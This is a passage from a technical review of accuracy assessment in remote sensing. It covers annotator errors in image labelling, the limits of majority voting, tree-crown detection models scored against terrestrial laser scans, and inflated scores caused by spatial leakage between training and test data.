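Systematic errors come from misreading the image or misunderstanding the task. In *Comparison Study* (2025), people were asked to trace the calving front, the edge where a glacier breaks off into the sea, in radar images. Some deliberately traced the rocky coastline too. Radoux and colleagues recommend training and local knowledge to prevent such errors, but they report no strong relationship between fieldwork experience and skill at reading images. This may be because land looks unfamiliar from above.

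Poor visibility can cause its own systematic errors. For *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in a water tank at three levels of cloudiness. Photographs of the same scenes in clear water provided the reference outlines. In moderately cloudy water, some volunteers drew the bright patches on a single rock as separate objects. In very cloudy water, they more often missed the rock or drew it roughly. People merged objects in the German cemetery, but they may also split them, depending on what the image shows.

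Many of the differences arose because volunteers interpreted the task differently, not because of visibility. Of the 79 volunteers who labelled clear images, 12 outlined the LEGO board on which the objects stood, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. Clearer instructions might have prevented this.

Interpreters may also repeat errors in labels they are shown. When Burmeister and colleagues had a person correct boxes drawn by a model, that person fixed only the clearly visible mistakes. The 2026 mapping guidelines therefore advise hiding the map's labels from the interpreters who check it. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) follows this advice when assessing US cropland maps, since an interpreter who saw the official label might just confirm it.

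Estimation errors occur even when the interpreter identifies everything correctly, and they are the only kind Radoux and colleagues measured. They took a detailed land-cover map of Wallonia in Belgium, treated it as the truth, and divided it into squares 360 metres across. A simulated interpreter examined randomly chosen points in each square, identified every point correctly, and labelled the square according to the proportions found. With 4 points per square, more than 15% of the labels were wrong. With 100 points, the error rate was still about 3.5% when "forest" meant at least half tree cover, and 6% when the label was the most common of eight classes.

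If trees cover 60% of a square, an interpreter who checks nine random points has a 27% chance of finding trees at fewer than half of them and labelling the square "not forest". With 100 points, the chance falls to about 2%. If trees cover 90% of the square, nine points make a mistake very unlikely. Radoux and colleagues therefore suggest starting with nine points and adding more until the result is clear. For the 50% definition of forest, this took an average of 27 points per square at a confidence level of 99.9%, compared with 144 in their fixed design.

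The labelling procedure can also introduce a consistent bias. Some definitions of forest require only 10% tree cover. Suppose interpreters divide a square of land into smaller squares and label each by whatever covers most of it. If scattered trees cover 15% of the land, it may be that no small square is mostly trees. Even careful interpreters will then all label the whole area "not forest", although it meets the definition.

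### What can several annotators correct?

If three interpreters each make independent errors on 10% of two-class items, the majority label is wrong on 2.8% of items, and with five interpreters it is wrong on 0.9%. Voting therefore works well against lapses of attention.

Adding interpreters to a majority vote makes the label less reliable when most people would misread the image. For example, if each interpreter has a 60% chance of getting an image wrong, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three interpreters and 68% of the time with five.

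Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016), in *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation*, found this problem in an online game in which 2,738 volunteers judged whether images contained cropland. The volunteers agreed more than 90% of the time on about four in five images. But when two experts checked 343 of the images, which were harder on average than the rest, the volunteers' majority answer differed from the expert answer on 22% of them. The experts themselves initially gave the same answer for only 66.5% of the sample. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them had answered "maybe", and they settled the disagreements with a third person.

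The game may have encouraged some of the shared mistakes. It awarded points for agreeing with the majority, so a volunteer could learn to repeat a common error. When clouds hid the land, many people answered "no", perhaps because the game asked whether there was cropland in the box on the screen and they couldn't see any. Collecting more votes would only have made that answer look more certain.

Radoux and colleagues are more optimistic and list using several contributors as one way to avoid systematic errors. This works if the error is one person's habit, such as tracing coastline as glacier, but not if many contributors share it.

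Combining tree outlines shows both effects. Mei, Steier and Iwaszczuk (2024), in *Integration Approach for Manual Generated Single Tree Crown Annotations*, developed a method that looks for areas most annotators assigned to the same tree and redraws the boundaries. In one part of Frankfurt, the individual sets of outlines had an overall IoU of 59% to 65% with tree cover estimated from the city's register, and the combined set reached 68%. The combined outlines also covered 82% of the registered tree centres, compared with 69% to 79% for the individual sets. Combining the outlines helped because some annotators had missed trees that others found, but outlines containing several trees remained in almost all of the eight areas tested.

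Having experts settle disagreements has a similar limitation. For *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), a land-cover data set for Dhaka, two groups of annotators labelled the same images and differed on 3.93% of the pixels. Experts later relabelled the areas where the groups differed. This can correct an error that only one group made, but if both groups mistook the same building site for bare soil, the experts would not review it.

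Extra interpreters can reduce estimation errors by examining different points. Three perfect interpreters who examine the same nine points will all get the same wrong estimate. If each examines a different random set of nine and they pool their results, they have effectively checked 27 points, and the error will usually shrink. Pooling won't remove bias from the labelling procedure.

Extra annotators cannot supply information that the image lacks. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024) used satellite images with an effective resolution of 4.88 metres, which is too coarse to separate the smallest fields where they lie close together. It recommends images with a resolution finer than 2 metres for drawing field boundaries. Trees hidden under other crowns have to be measured from the ground.

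## What happens when tree-detection models are tested against laser scans made on the ground?

An evaluator who doubts hand-drawn labels can measure the trees from the ground instead. Allen and colleagues mapped the trees in 34 forest plots with a terrestrial laser scanner, turned the scans into reference outlines, and scored two popular tree-detection models against them. The better model had an AP50 of 0.670 on hand-drawn labels at one Spanish site and 0.094 on laser-derived labels at another. The two sites are different forests, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

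### The forests and the models

The scanned plots were all in unmanaged forest and measured 30 by 30 metres. Nineteen were in the Alto Tajo Natural Park in central Spain and 15 were around Joensuu in eastern Finland. The scans contained 2,658 crowns that were at least partly visible from the air, 1,387 in Spain and 1,271 in Finland. Most crowns were small, and the average visible area was about 10 square metres, equal to a circle 3.6 metres across. One plot had 21 visible crowns and another had 186.

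For comparison, the team used drone photographs of nine plots at Almorox, also in central Spain. Annotators had outlined the crowns there by hand, and there were no laser scans of the trees.

Both models were pretrained. DeepForest draws a rectangle around each tree. Its developers trained it on labels that software had derived from airborne lidar, then refined it with hand-drawn labels from Californian forests. Detectree2 draws irregular outlines, and its developers trained it on hand-drawn crowns in tropical forest.

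Allen and colleagues tested both models without retraining them, partly because most people use these tools that way. Retraining would also have been difficult because each laser plot covered only part of a larger photograph, so a model trained on that photograph would have learned to ignore the unlabelled trees around the plot.

### From laser scan to crown outline

The team turned the scans into outlines seen from above in six steps:

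1. They set up the scanner at points 10 metres apart, scanned once upright and once on its side at each point, and added some scans from outside the plot.
2. Software divided the resulting cloud of points into individual trees, and people then corrected its work extensively by hand.
3. For each tree, software made a map of the crown's upper surface, with a height for every 2-centimetre cell.
4. It laid all these maps over a single grid covering the plot and recorded which tree was highest in each cell.
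5. It joined the cells belonging to each tree into an outline. If a tree appeared as several separate patches, the software kept only the largest, and it filled any holes.
6. The team moved the outlines onto the drone photograph together, keeping the distances between crowns. They then adjusted individual crowns by hand where the photograph was slightly distorted.

Where crowns interlock, the fourth step assigns each spot to the tree whose branches are highest there. Giving the whole overlap to the taller tree would be simpler, but a short tree's branches can lie above the lower branches of a taller neighbour. A tree completely beneath others gets no outline.

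Aligning the outlines with the photographs was difficult. Surveyors often place markers on the ground to fix the position of an aerial image, but the measured heights of the markers here were wrong by 50 to 60 centimetres, which distorted the orthomosaics too much for them to match the scans. Leaving the markers out gave more accurate crown shapes but could shift a whole image by several metres, so the team corrected the shift by hand. Tilting the ground plane by only 3 or 4 degrees also made alignment impossible.

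The laser labels still depend partly on human judgement, because people corrected how the scan was divided into individual trees and fitted the outlines to the photograph by eye. Unlike annotators working only from a photograph, they could see the trunks.

### The scores

The team compared the models only on boxes, although Detectree2 can also draw outlines. They calculated separate scores for canopy trees, defined as those at least 75% as tall as the tallest in the same plot. There are no canopy scores for Almorox. The paper's text sometimes swaps values between models or sites, so the figures below come from its results table.

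| Site and labels | Model | AP50, all trees | AP50, canopy | AP75, all trees | AP75, canopy | F1, all trees | F1, canopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almorox, Spain (by hand) | DeepForest | 0.385 | – | 0.036 | – | 0.523 | – |
| | Detectree2 | 0.670 | – | 0.375 | – | 0.674 | – |
| Alto Tajo, Spain (laser) | DeepForest | 0.050 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.196 | 0.361 |
| | Detectree2 | 0.094 | 0.365 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.227 | 0.472 |
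| Joensuu, Finland (laser) | DeepForest | 0.105 | 0.257 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.284 | 0.445 |
| | Detectree2 | 0.142 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.311 | 0.458 |

Both models had an AP50 at least seven times higher at Almorox than at Alto Tajo. Counting only canopy trees closed just under half of that gap for Detectree2. At the stricter threshold, neither model did well on any laser-scanned plot, even for canopy trees.

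The models' main weakness was that they missed trees. Detectree2's precision for canopy trees was similar to its precision at Almorox, but its recall was lower. Neither model found more than half of the trees on the laser-scanned plots, whereas most earlier studies that used hand-drawn labels report recall above 50%.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

The score of 0.670 is the apparent accuracy at Almorox, and 0.094 is something close to the true accuracy at Alto Tajo. The difference between them does not measure inflation, because the scores come from different trees and no plot had both kinds of label.

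The two sites have different dominant trees, although Allen and colleagues describe them as ecologically similar because both are unmanaged Mediterranean forests where water is scarce. Stone pine, which has a broad, umbrella-shaped crown, dominates Almorox, while up to four species, two pines and two oaks, dominate the plots at Alto Tajo. A model could therefore detect trees much more accurately at one site than at the other, even if both had perfect labels.

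Detectree2's AP50 differed by only 0.05 between Alto Tajo and the Finnish plots, even though the Finnish spruces, pines and birches grow in a very different climate. A large change of forest therefore made little difference when the type of label stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the labels caused much of the drop from Almorox. But two scanned sites are too few to show how much scores normally vary between forests. Both sites also had mostly small crowns, which may be harder to detect than those at Almorox.

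The two sets of labels also differed in which trees they included. The annotators at Almorox left out understory growth, while the laser reference included every crown with some part open to the sky. The canopy score of 0.365 is therefore a fairer comparison with 0.670 than the score for all trees. The annotators also used trunk positions as a guide where surveyors had recorded them, so their labels may be more accurate than most hand-drawn ones. If so, the score of 0.670 may be less inflated than the comparison suggests.

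It is still plausible that the labels have a large effect, because the annotators in Frankfurt and Darmstadt missed or merged so many trees. Labelling the same plots both ways would separate the effect of the labels from that of the forest. When Allen and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2025, they said they would release the data and the models' predictions, which would let others draw labels by hand on the same photographs.

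### How the scoring affects the result

Small alignment errors matter most at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75. For a crown 3.6 metres wide, a box of the right size can be up to 1.2 metres out of place and still reach an IoU of 0.5, but only about half a metre out of place to reach 0.75. In the Spanish plot with the smallest crowns, which average 3.4 square metres, the limit at 0.75 is about 30 centimetres.

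Allen and colleagues describe the remaining misalignment as very minor but give no measurement. Misalignment probably can't explain the fall in AP50, but it could explain part of the fall in AP75. The hand-drawn labels at Almorox aren't misaligned because the annotators drew them directly on the photographs.

Scoring boxes instead of outlines makes the test easier, because a few misplaced branches change the outline more than the box around it. Detectree2's scores for full outlines might therefore have been even lower.

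Mistakes in the laser reference would lower the scores too. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning and Unsupervised Segmentation Methods*, presented at a congress in July 2026, Wang, Yao and Yin compared four ways of dividing laser scans into trees and found that overlapping crowns reduced the number of trees correctly separated. They also cite a 2026 benchmark of ground-based scans in which accuracy varied greatly between types of forest. Allen and colleagues corrected their scans by hand but do not report how many errors remained. If the models don't share those errors, their true accuracy is somewhat higher than their laser scores.

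The canopy scores are probably too high for a different reason. To decide whether a prediction belonged to the canopy, the team gave it the height of the reference tree whose crown covered more than half of it. They discarded predictions that had no such tree. A box that covers two neighbouring crowns equally would therefore be excluded instead of counting as a false positive.

Suppose a model makes 10 predictions in a plot. Five match canopy trees, two lie on canopy trees but fit them badly, and three each cover two neighbouring crowns equally. Its precision is 5/10, or 0.50. Discarding the three merged predictions raises precision to 5/7, or 0.71, but doesn't change recall, because the merged trees still count as missed. The discarded predictions may therefore partly explain why precision was similar for canopy trees and for the hand-labelled site.

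The team also tuned two settings to get the best AP50 at each site: the size of the image tiles, and how much two predictions could overlap before the software removed one. They tuned these on the same plots they used for the final scores and reported F1 at the most favourable confidence cut-off, so the scores are close to the best these models could have achieved without retraining. At Alto Tajo, the team rejected the best-scoring tile width in one case because, at 10 metres, it was too small for some canopy trees, but this hardly changed Detectree2's overall score.

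The team tuned the models at all three sites, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between sites. Because the reported scores come from tuned models, someone who uses the models in a new forest without reference data for choosing the settings should expect lower scores. The model version could also matter. Detectree2's developers have released several trained versions, and Allen and colleagues do not say which one they used.

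### Missing trees and merged crowns

Allen and colleagues offer two explanations for the low recall. One is that annotators leave out many of the smaller trees below the main canopy, which are often in shadow or barely visible. A model trained on such labels may leave out these trees too, and each one then counts as a miss when the model's detections are compared with the laser reference.

The other explanation is that annotators' outlines don't correspond to individual trees. Annotators tend to place boundaries at obvious breaks in the canopy, even where these don't separate trees. Examples in the study include two tight groups whose trees are hard to tell apart from above, and a single tree that looks much like those groups.

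Detectree2's scores at the two thresholds fit this explanation. Its AP75 was 56% of its AP50 on the hand-drawn labels, but only 14% for canopy trees at Alto Tajo. Its boundaries seem to match those drawn by annotators much better than they match the trees' actual outlines. However, misaligned labels would produce the same pattern. The evidence about boundaries also comes only from Detectree2, because DeepForest's boundaries matched the reference poorly everywhere, including at Almorox, where its AP75 was only 9% of its AP50.

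The team illustrates these errors but doesn't count them, so it is unclear which type lowers the scores more. The canopy scores suggest that both matter, because ignoring the smaller trees raises the scores considerably but still leaves them well below those at Almorox.

### Is the information missing from the photographs?

Allen and colleagues also suggest that poor results in closed forest "could be a fundamental limitation of the aerial perspective". If so, a photograph taken from above doesn't contain enough information to separate the crowns and map individual trees reliably. They recommend outlining single trees only where the canopy is open. They point to OAM-TCD, a global data set whose annotators marked areas as "closed canopy" when they couldn't clearly distinguish the trees.

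If poor labels are the whole problem, a model trained on laser-derived outlines should do much better with the same photographs. If the photographs lack the information needed to outline the trees, better labels would make the measured accuracy more reliable but would not improve the model. Improving it would require another instrument or photographs that contain more information.

The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because the team didn't train a model on laser-derived labels. DeepForest and Detectree2 were both trained at least partly on hand-drawn outlines from other kinds of forest, so their failure shows little about what a better-trained model could find. Allen and colleagues accept that much sharper images and better ways of combining tiles might help, and that differences in colour between species may make crowns easier to separate in diverse forests.

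The two claims are also connected, because information missing from a photograph can lead the annotator and the model to the same mistake, as in the earlier Covid-19 example.

The main evidence for a limit comes from airborne lidar, whose height data might make crowns easier to separate. *Benchmarking airborne laser scanning tree segmentation algorithms in broadleaf forests* (Cao, Ball and colleagues, 2023) tested four widely used algorithms on one hectare of Wytham Woods in England and one hectare of rainforest at Sepilok in Malaysian Borneo, using ground-based scans as the reference at both sites.

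The team aligned the ground and airborne scans using nine branch crossings high in the canopy that were recognisable in both. The remaining error was about 0.19 metres at Sepilok and 0.63 metres at Wytham. The team then gave each point in the airborne scan the most common tree label among the nearby points in the ground scan. People rated how well the airborne data represented each tree, and the team excluded trees with low ratings from the test. As in the study by Allen and colleagues, a prediction counted as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more, and the published scores came from the best settings.

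The algorithms did much better on tall trees. At Sepilok, the most accurate one, AMS3D, had an F1 of 0.71 for trees 55 to 65 metres tall and averaged 0.49 for trees 25 to 55 metres tall. At Wytham, where the airborne scan was far less detailed, AMS3D had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.41 for the tallest trees, which gives an F1 of 0.45.

For understory trees, which the team defined as those below 25 metres at Sepilok and below 15 metres at Wytham, precision and recall were under 0.1 in almost every case. The exception was one algorithm at Sepilok with a precision of 0.33, but its recall was only 0.01. Three of the algorithms found too few small trees, and AMS3D found far too many:

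| | Reference trees in the understory | Three other algorithms | AMS3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepilok | 153 | 16, 17 and 45 | 728 |
| Wytham | 11 | 0, 0 and 1 | 132 |

These algorithms separate trees using rules about height, spacing and point density rather than learning from labels, so poor hand-drawn labels can't explain their failures. This supports the view that small trees are hard to find from above even when no annotator is involved.

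It still doesn't prove that the information is missing. The airborne scan of Wytham had only about 7 points per square metre, so it recorded little of the smaller trees. But the Sepilok scan had 139, and the algorithms failed there even on understory trees that the laser had covered well. Better algorithms might find those trees, and Cao and colleagues suggest that much denser scans from drones might help. The airborne and ground scans were also made more than a year apart at Wytham and about three years apart at Sepilok, so some trees will have grown or fallen in between, which could have lowered the scores a little.

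Cao and colleagues also found that a realistic tree count can be misleading. With one setting, AMS3D predicted roughly the right number and mix of sizes of trees at Sepilok, but most of its predicted trees did not correspond to real ones. Its segmentation was most accurate with a different setting. An evaluator with only a field survey that listed trees without their positions might have chosen the first setting.

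### Are published accuracy claims "substantially inflated"?

Emily Lines and Matthew Allen, two of the researchers behind the laser comparison, later stated their conclusion more strongly. In a chapter of the *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale and colleagues, November 2025), they and Amandine Debus wrote that ground-checked data had shown published precision and F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.9 for mapping trees from the air to be "substantially inflated". They cited the studies by Allen and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues.

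The evidence makes inflation likely but doesn't show how large it is. Neither study scored a model against both hand-drawn and laser-derived labels of the same trees, and Cao and colleagues did not test photographs. One of the high scores the chapter cites came from a tree plantation in China, while the laser comparison covered only unmanaged forest. Plantation trees usually stand in regular rows and are of similar age, so a model may really be able to outline them well.

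The chapter also describes trees below the canopy as impossible to see in aerial data. The earlier paper said only that shadows or image faults make some small trees practically invisible, and that a model might be able to find others that annotators usually leave out.

According to the chapter, at best between 10% and 36% of canopy trees are "well identified" in aerial photographs. These figures closely resemble the AP50 scores in the laser comparison, but AP50 is not a share of trees. It is a lower bound on the share the model finds, because precision is never above 1. An AP50 of 0.365 means Detectree2 found at least about 36% of the canopy trees at Alto Tajo when the evaluator accepted all its predictions. Recall never reached 50% on the laser plots, so the real share was between 36% and 50%.

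Ball, Hickman and colleagues (2023) introduced Detectree2 in *Accurate delineation of individual tree crowns in tropical forests* as a way to map upper-canopy trees, a narrower claim than the chapter might suggest. They trained and tested it on 3,797 hand-drawn crowns from three sites in Malaysian Borneo and one in French Guiana. Its F1 score was 0.64 overall and 0.74 for the tallest trees.

The developers' overall F1 is most closely comparable with Detectree2's canopy scores on the laser plots, which were 0.472 in Spain and 0.458 in Finland. These scores are about 0.17 to 0.18 lower, a much smaller drop than the one to 0.227 for all trees at Alto Tajo. Using a model trained in the tropics in a very different forest may explain some of the drop, but unfamiliar trees alone don't seem to be enough to lower the score. Almorox was just as unfamiliar to the model, and its F1 there was 0.674, slightly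 higher than in the forests where its developers had trained it.

Allen and colleagues cite a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.61 for DeepForest on hand-drawn labels in California. *FG-TreeSeg* (2026) lists an AP50 of 0.499 for the model on aerial photographs from a US network of ecological research sites. DeepForest's AP50 was 0.385 at Almorox and 0.050 at Alto Tajo. Its developers trained it in open forest with a single layer of trees, so dense, multi-layered forest is a particularly hard test.

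Researchers who build these data sets have also found faults in the labels. For *Empowering tree-scale monitoring over large areas*, Liang, Wang and colleagues assembled about 600,000 crown outlines from 11 sites in nine countries. They checked the existing labels from six sites, including those from the original Detectree2 study, and found missing trees, wrong boundaries and merged crowns. James Ball, who led the Detectree2 study, is a co-author.

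Liang and colleagues corrected these labels, but again by looking at the images, and several forestry experts checked the results. Liang and colleagues accept that their labels will inevitably differ somewhat from the real trees, because annotators can't see small trees beneath larger ones and may confuse neighbouring crowns with a similar texture. Their benchmark is much larger than earlier ones, but it can't measure how well a model finds trees that the annotators couldn't make out.

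### Better results for large trees

The Open Forest Observatory's *Detecting, mapping, and taxonomically classifying trees using RGB drone imagery* (2026) reports more encouraging results from more than 200 forested sites in California where surveyors had also mapped the trees on the ground. The team compared several deep learning models with a simpler method that finds high points in a map of canopy height. The best choice depended on forest structure. When the team grouped the sites by structure and chose the best method for each group, median recall and precision for overstory trees, those in the upper layer, were both above 80%.

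Drone photographs were enough to find most of the taller trees at a typical site, which counts against the broadest version of the claim about aerial images. This result doesn't show that the models can outline crowns accurately. Forest surveys normally record where a tree stands, not the edge of its crown, so a prediction can match the right tree and still have the wrong shape. The canopy-height method also uses more than a single view from above, because software calculates heights from many overlapping photographs. And although the median was above 80%, results could be much worse at some sites.

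*Large trees of the Sierra Nevada, California* (2026) compares the crowns predicted by one model with outlines of 20,273 giant sequoias derived from airborne lidar and with hand-drawn outlines of other trees. The model agreed about equally well with both, although it drew the sequoia crowns somewhat too small. If hand-drawn labels had greatly inflated the score, agreement with the lidar outlines should have been clearly worse. However, very large trees may also be easier to outline.

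The two references again cover different trees, so differences in difficulty could hide some inflation. The researchers calculated precision and recall only for the hand-drawn crowns, so the lidar comparison shows how well the model outlined the sequoias it found, but not how many false crowns it drew. The model also made the familiar mistake of merging two neighbouring crowns into one, which produced most of its predicted crowns larger than 400 square metres.

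## How much do scores rise when training and test images overlap or adjoin?

A score can be too high even when every label is correct, if the test images are too similar to the training images. This happens easily in remote sensing, where developers often cut both sets from the same few large images.

Sometimes training and test tiles contain the same pixels, so the test includes material the model has already seen. Other tiles share no pixels but lie close together, and nearby places tend to look alike, which is known as spatial autocorrelation. A tile of beech forest probably has more beech forest beside it, photographed on the same day and in the same light. In *Spatial dependence between training and test sets*, Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues (2021) point out that spatial autocorrelation can help a classifier, because a pixel's surroundings hold clues about its class, but can also lead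 researchers to overestimate accuracy.

### Patches that share pixels

Many models classify one pixel at a time using a small square centred on it, called a patch. Two patches with different centres can contain mostly the same pixels. If the patches are 19 pixels wide and their centres lie 5 pixels apart along one axis, they share an area of 14 by 19 pixels, or 74% of each patch. At the same distance, patches 9 pixels wide share 44% of their area, and patches 5 pixels wide do not overlap.

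Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for avoiding overlap in *Ten Architectures, One Error*. A patch of radius r extends r pixels from its centre in each direction, so it is 2r + 1 pixels wide. Training and test patches overlap unless their centres are at least 2r + 1 pixels apart horizontally or vertically, which for 19-pixel patches means 19 pixels.

*Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Alkhatib, 2026) measured the overlap between training and test patches in a widely used benchmark image from the University of Pavia in Italy. Hyperspectral images record light in many narrow wavelength bands, which helps to tell materials apart. The Pavia image has 42,776 labelled pixels in nine classes, such as asphalt, meadow and bare soil. Alkhatib trained on only 94 pixels per class, about 2% of the total. But random selection scattered them across the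 whole image, so 23.28% of the area of 5-pixel test patches also lay inside a training patch of the same class, rising to 77.02% for 19-pixel patches. Choosing training pixels further from the test pixels reduced these figures to 0.83% and 4.66%.

Alkhatib then trained six models with 9-pixel patches under both kinds of sampling. The overlap was 45.29% with random sampling and 1.75% with the non-random, more widely separated sampling.

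| Model | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, non-random sampling | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (an older statistical method) | 62.15% | 51.25% | 10.90 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 69.50% | 50.15% | 19.35 |
| MorpMamba | 81.07% | 48.45% | 32.62 |
| 2D convolutional network | 86.97% | 48.16% | 38.81 |
| Vision transformer | 91.78% | 51.07% | 40.71 |
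| 3D convolutional network | 96.17% | 55.20% | 40.97 |

Scores fell far more for the deep models, which are designed to use the spatial arrangement of pixels, than for the two simpler ones, as one would expect if the deep models had benefited from test patches that overlapped their training patches. The best model led the support vector machine by 34 points under random sampling but only 4 under non-random sampling. The 4-point lead is uncertain because the non-random results typically varied by 5 to 9 points from run to run.

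Shared pixels probably don't account for the whole drop. Non-random sampling also removes close neighbours from the training set, and it can make the training examples less varied, for instance if all the asphalt comes from one street. Alkhatib calculated the overlap for different patch sizes from the patches' positions, without retraining the models at each size, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy rises as overlap grows from 23% to 77%.

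Exact copies are the most extreme form of overlap. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) describe such a case in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*. Their data set contained 408 scenes, each stored as an original and two mirror images. When they kept all three versions of a scene on the same side of the split, two models had a mean IoU, averaged over six land-use classes, of 0.466 and 0.558. When they split the files without regard to scene, the scores rose to 0.781 and 0.799. Both models also trained for longer in the second case, so the copies may not explain the entire rise. (Test questions that appear in a language model's training text cause a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

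### Neighbours that share no pixels

A classifier that classifies each pixel from its own spectrum can show the effect of proximity alone, because it has no patches to overlap. Faghih and colleagues tested one on Salinas, a hyperspectral image of farmland with 16 classes. It gives each test pixel the class of the training pixel with the most similar spectrum.

In a random split, 47.69% of the test pixels touched a training pixel, and the classifier's F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.929. Putting training and test pixels in separate chunks of the image, with a gap between them, lowered F1 to 0.819. Pixels in the same field are nearly identical, so a test pixel is easy to classify when the model has trained on the one next to it. This may be why two 2026 papers cited by Faghih and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy on Salinas after training on at most 1% of the labelled pixels.

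Kattenborn and colleagues measured the same effect for deep learning in 2022, using drone photographs of 47 forest sites in Germany's Black Forest. They cut each 100-by-100-metre site into about 1,500 tiles that adjoined but did not overlap. They then trained a model to mark the tree species in each tile, using 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites. They tested it separately on the remaining tiles from those sites and on seven sites not used in training.

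The test on familiar sites overstated F1 by 14.6% with 40 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 27.9% with 10. The team scored the same trained model both times, so a difference in training data can't explain the gap. The tiles were 2.56 metres wide, so a single tree crown could span several and appear in both training and test. Flipping the training images or changing their colours, a common way to stop models from memorising, did not reduce the inflation.

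*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) reports an even larger drop for predictions of forest biomass, the total weight of the trees, in central Africa. The team used field measurements of 11.8 million trees, combined into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. The model explained 53% of the variation in biomass when they split the squares randomly into training and test sets, but 14% when they divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and tested on clusters left out of training.

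The model's typical error on the held-out clusters was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere. The team also trained a model only on map coordinates, and it did about as well as the one with satellite data. This suggests that the original model had mostly learned where biomass was high, rather than what high biomass looks like from space. It could fill in values between nearby measurements but was of little use in an unmeasured region.

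### Can leakage change which model looks best?

Faghih and colleagues trained ten models on Salinas, with the same amount of tuning for each, to check whether leakage raises every score equally. If it did, the scores would still be safe to use for choosing a model. Average F1 was 0.165 lower with separate training and test areas than with a random split. Because separating the areas also left fewer training pixels, the team repeated the random split with an equally small training set. The average drop was then 0.147, so the smaller training set accounted for only 0.018.

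The drops ranged from 0.074 to 0.228, and the ranking changed. SpectralFormer came third in the random split, with an F1 of 0.971, but eighth in the separated one, with 0.732. A support vector machine was fourth in both, but its lead over several neural networks grew from almost nothing to a clear margin. The two best models kept their places, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78, so the random split was still a rough guide to which models were good.

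These figures come from one image and one way of dividing it. The test pixels also differed somewhat between the splits. The pixels the team excluded from the separated test were easier than average, which probably made the drop look a little larger. Several models had to use smaller patches than their developers intended.

Leakage can also affect which equipment seems worth buying. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (Kang, 2026) examines whether farm vehicles need a near-infrared camera in addition to a colour one. The data set's official split put each recorded drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, but different drives had visited the same fields, so images of one field could appear in both sets. Under that split, near-infrared seemed to help find the edges of rice paddies. The advantage disappeared when Kang tested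 on fields that the model had not seen, although the data came from only three sites.

### Where the effect is small or hard to measure

Not every study finds that nearby training data raises scores. *Fields of The World*, by Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark for outlining farm fields in satellite images from 24 countries. The team grouped the images, each 1,536 metres wide, into blocks of three by three and assigned whole blocks to training, validation or test. Every image in a test block except the middle one could therefore adjoin a training image.

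To test whether direct contact with training images raised scores, the team compared test images that had a training image beside them with those that did not. They found no statistically significant difference in any country and concluded that spatial autocorrelation was not influencing the test results.

The comparison makes a large benefit from direct contact unlikely, but it can't support that broader conclusion. Even the middle image of a block is only about 1.5 kilometres from the nearest possible training image, and it probably shows similar crops, soils and field shapes. If being in the same district raises the scores of all test images equally, comparing them with one another won't reveal the increase, but testing in districts without training images would. A small effect could also have gone undetected, especially in countries with few test images. Since 80% of the blocks went to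 training, only about a fifth of the test images would have had no training image beside them.

In *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting*, Abdi and Wang (2025) mapped Swedish tree species from satellite data. They trained a gradient boosting model, not a deep network, on 10-metre pixels inside forest inventory plots. Its scores fell sharply as they separated training from test data, but it is unclear why.

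| How they divided the pixels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.93 |
| By plot | 0.68 |
| In 60-metre blocks | 0.82 |
| In 100-metre blocks | 0.69 |
| In 150-metre blocks | 0.71 |
| In 200-metre blocks | 0.63 |

Abdi and Wang attribute the fall from 0.82 to 0.63 to a shortage of training data, and they chose the 60-metre blocks for their final map. Their explanation is plausible for rare species. They had only 46 plots of aspen, for example, so moving a few whole plots to the test set removes much of what the model can learn about the species. But unlike Faghih and colleagues, they didn't repeat the random split with less training data, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

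The 60-metre blocks were probably also too small to prevent leakage. Abdi and Wang enlarged some plots to a radius of 20 or 30 metres to get more pixels of the rarer species. A plot with a 30-metre radius is 60 metres across, so it fits inside a 60-metre block only if it is exactly centred. A plot with a 20-metre radius would fit about one time in nine if its position were random. Many of these plots must therefore have crossed a block boundary, which could put pixels from one plot in both training and test. Splitting by plot prevents this, and its F1 of 0.68 is much closer to the results for the larger blocks.

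In the Kathmandu study, the original scenes did not overlap, so the team could measure the effect of proximity without shared pixels. Splitting the scenes by block rather than at random lowered the mean IoU of five models by 0.051 to 0.095. However, more than three quarters of each drop came from one of the three test blocks. That block contained almost no river, one of the six classes, and all five models did badly there. In another block, the scores were about the same as in the random split. The average drop may therefore reflect one unusual part of the valley as much as leakage. However, the team had lost the map coordinates and could only separate scenes by the order in which the software had exported them. Some neighbouring scenes were probably still split between the training and test sets, which would make the measured drop too small.

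### Is a block split too strict?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that block splits can make an accurate map look inaccurate. Their paper, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, is a reply to studies like the one by Ploton and colleagues. Spatial cross-validation divides the data into separate areas and tests the model on each area in turn, after training it on the others.

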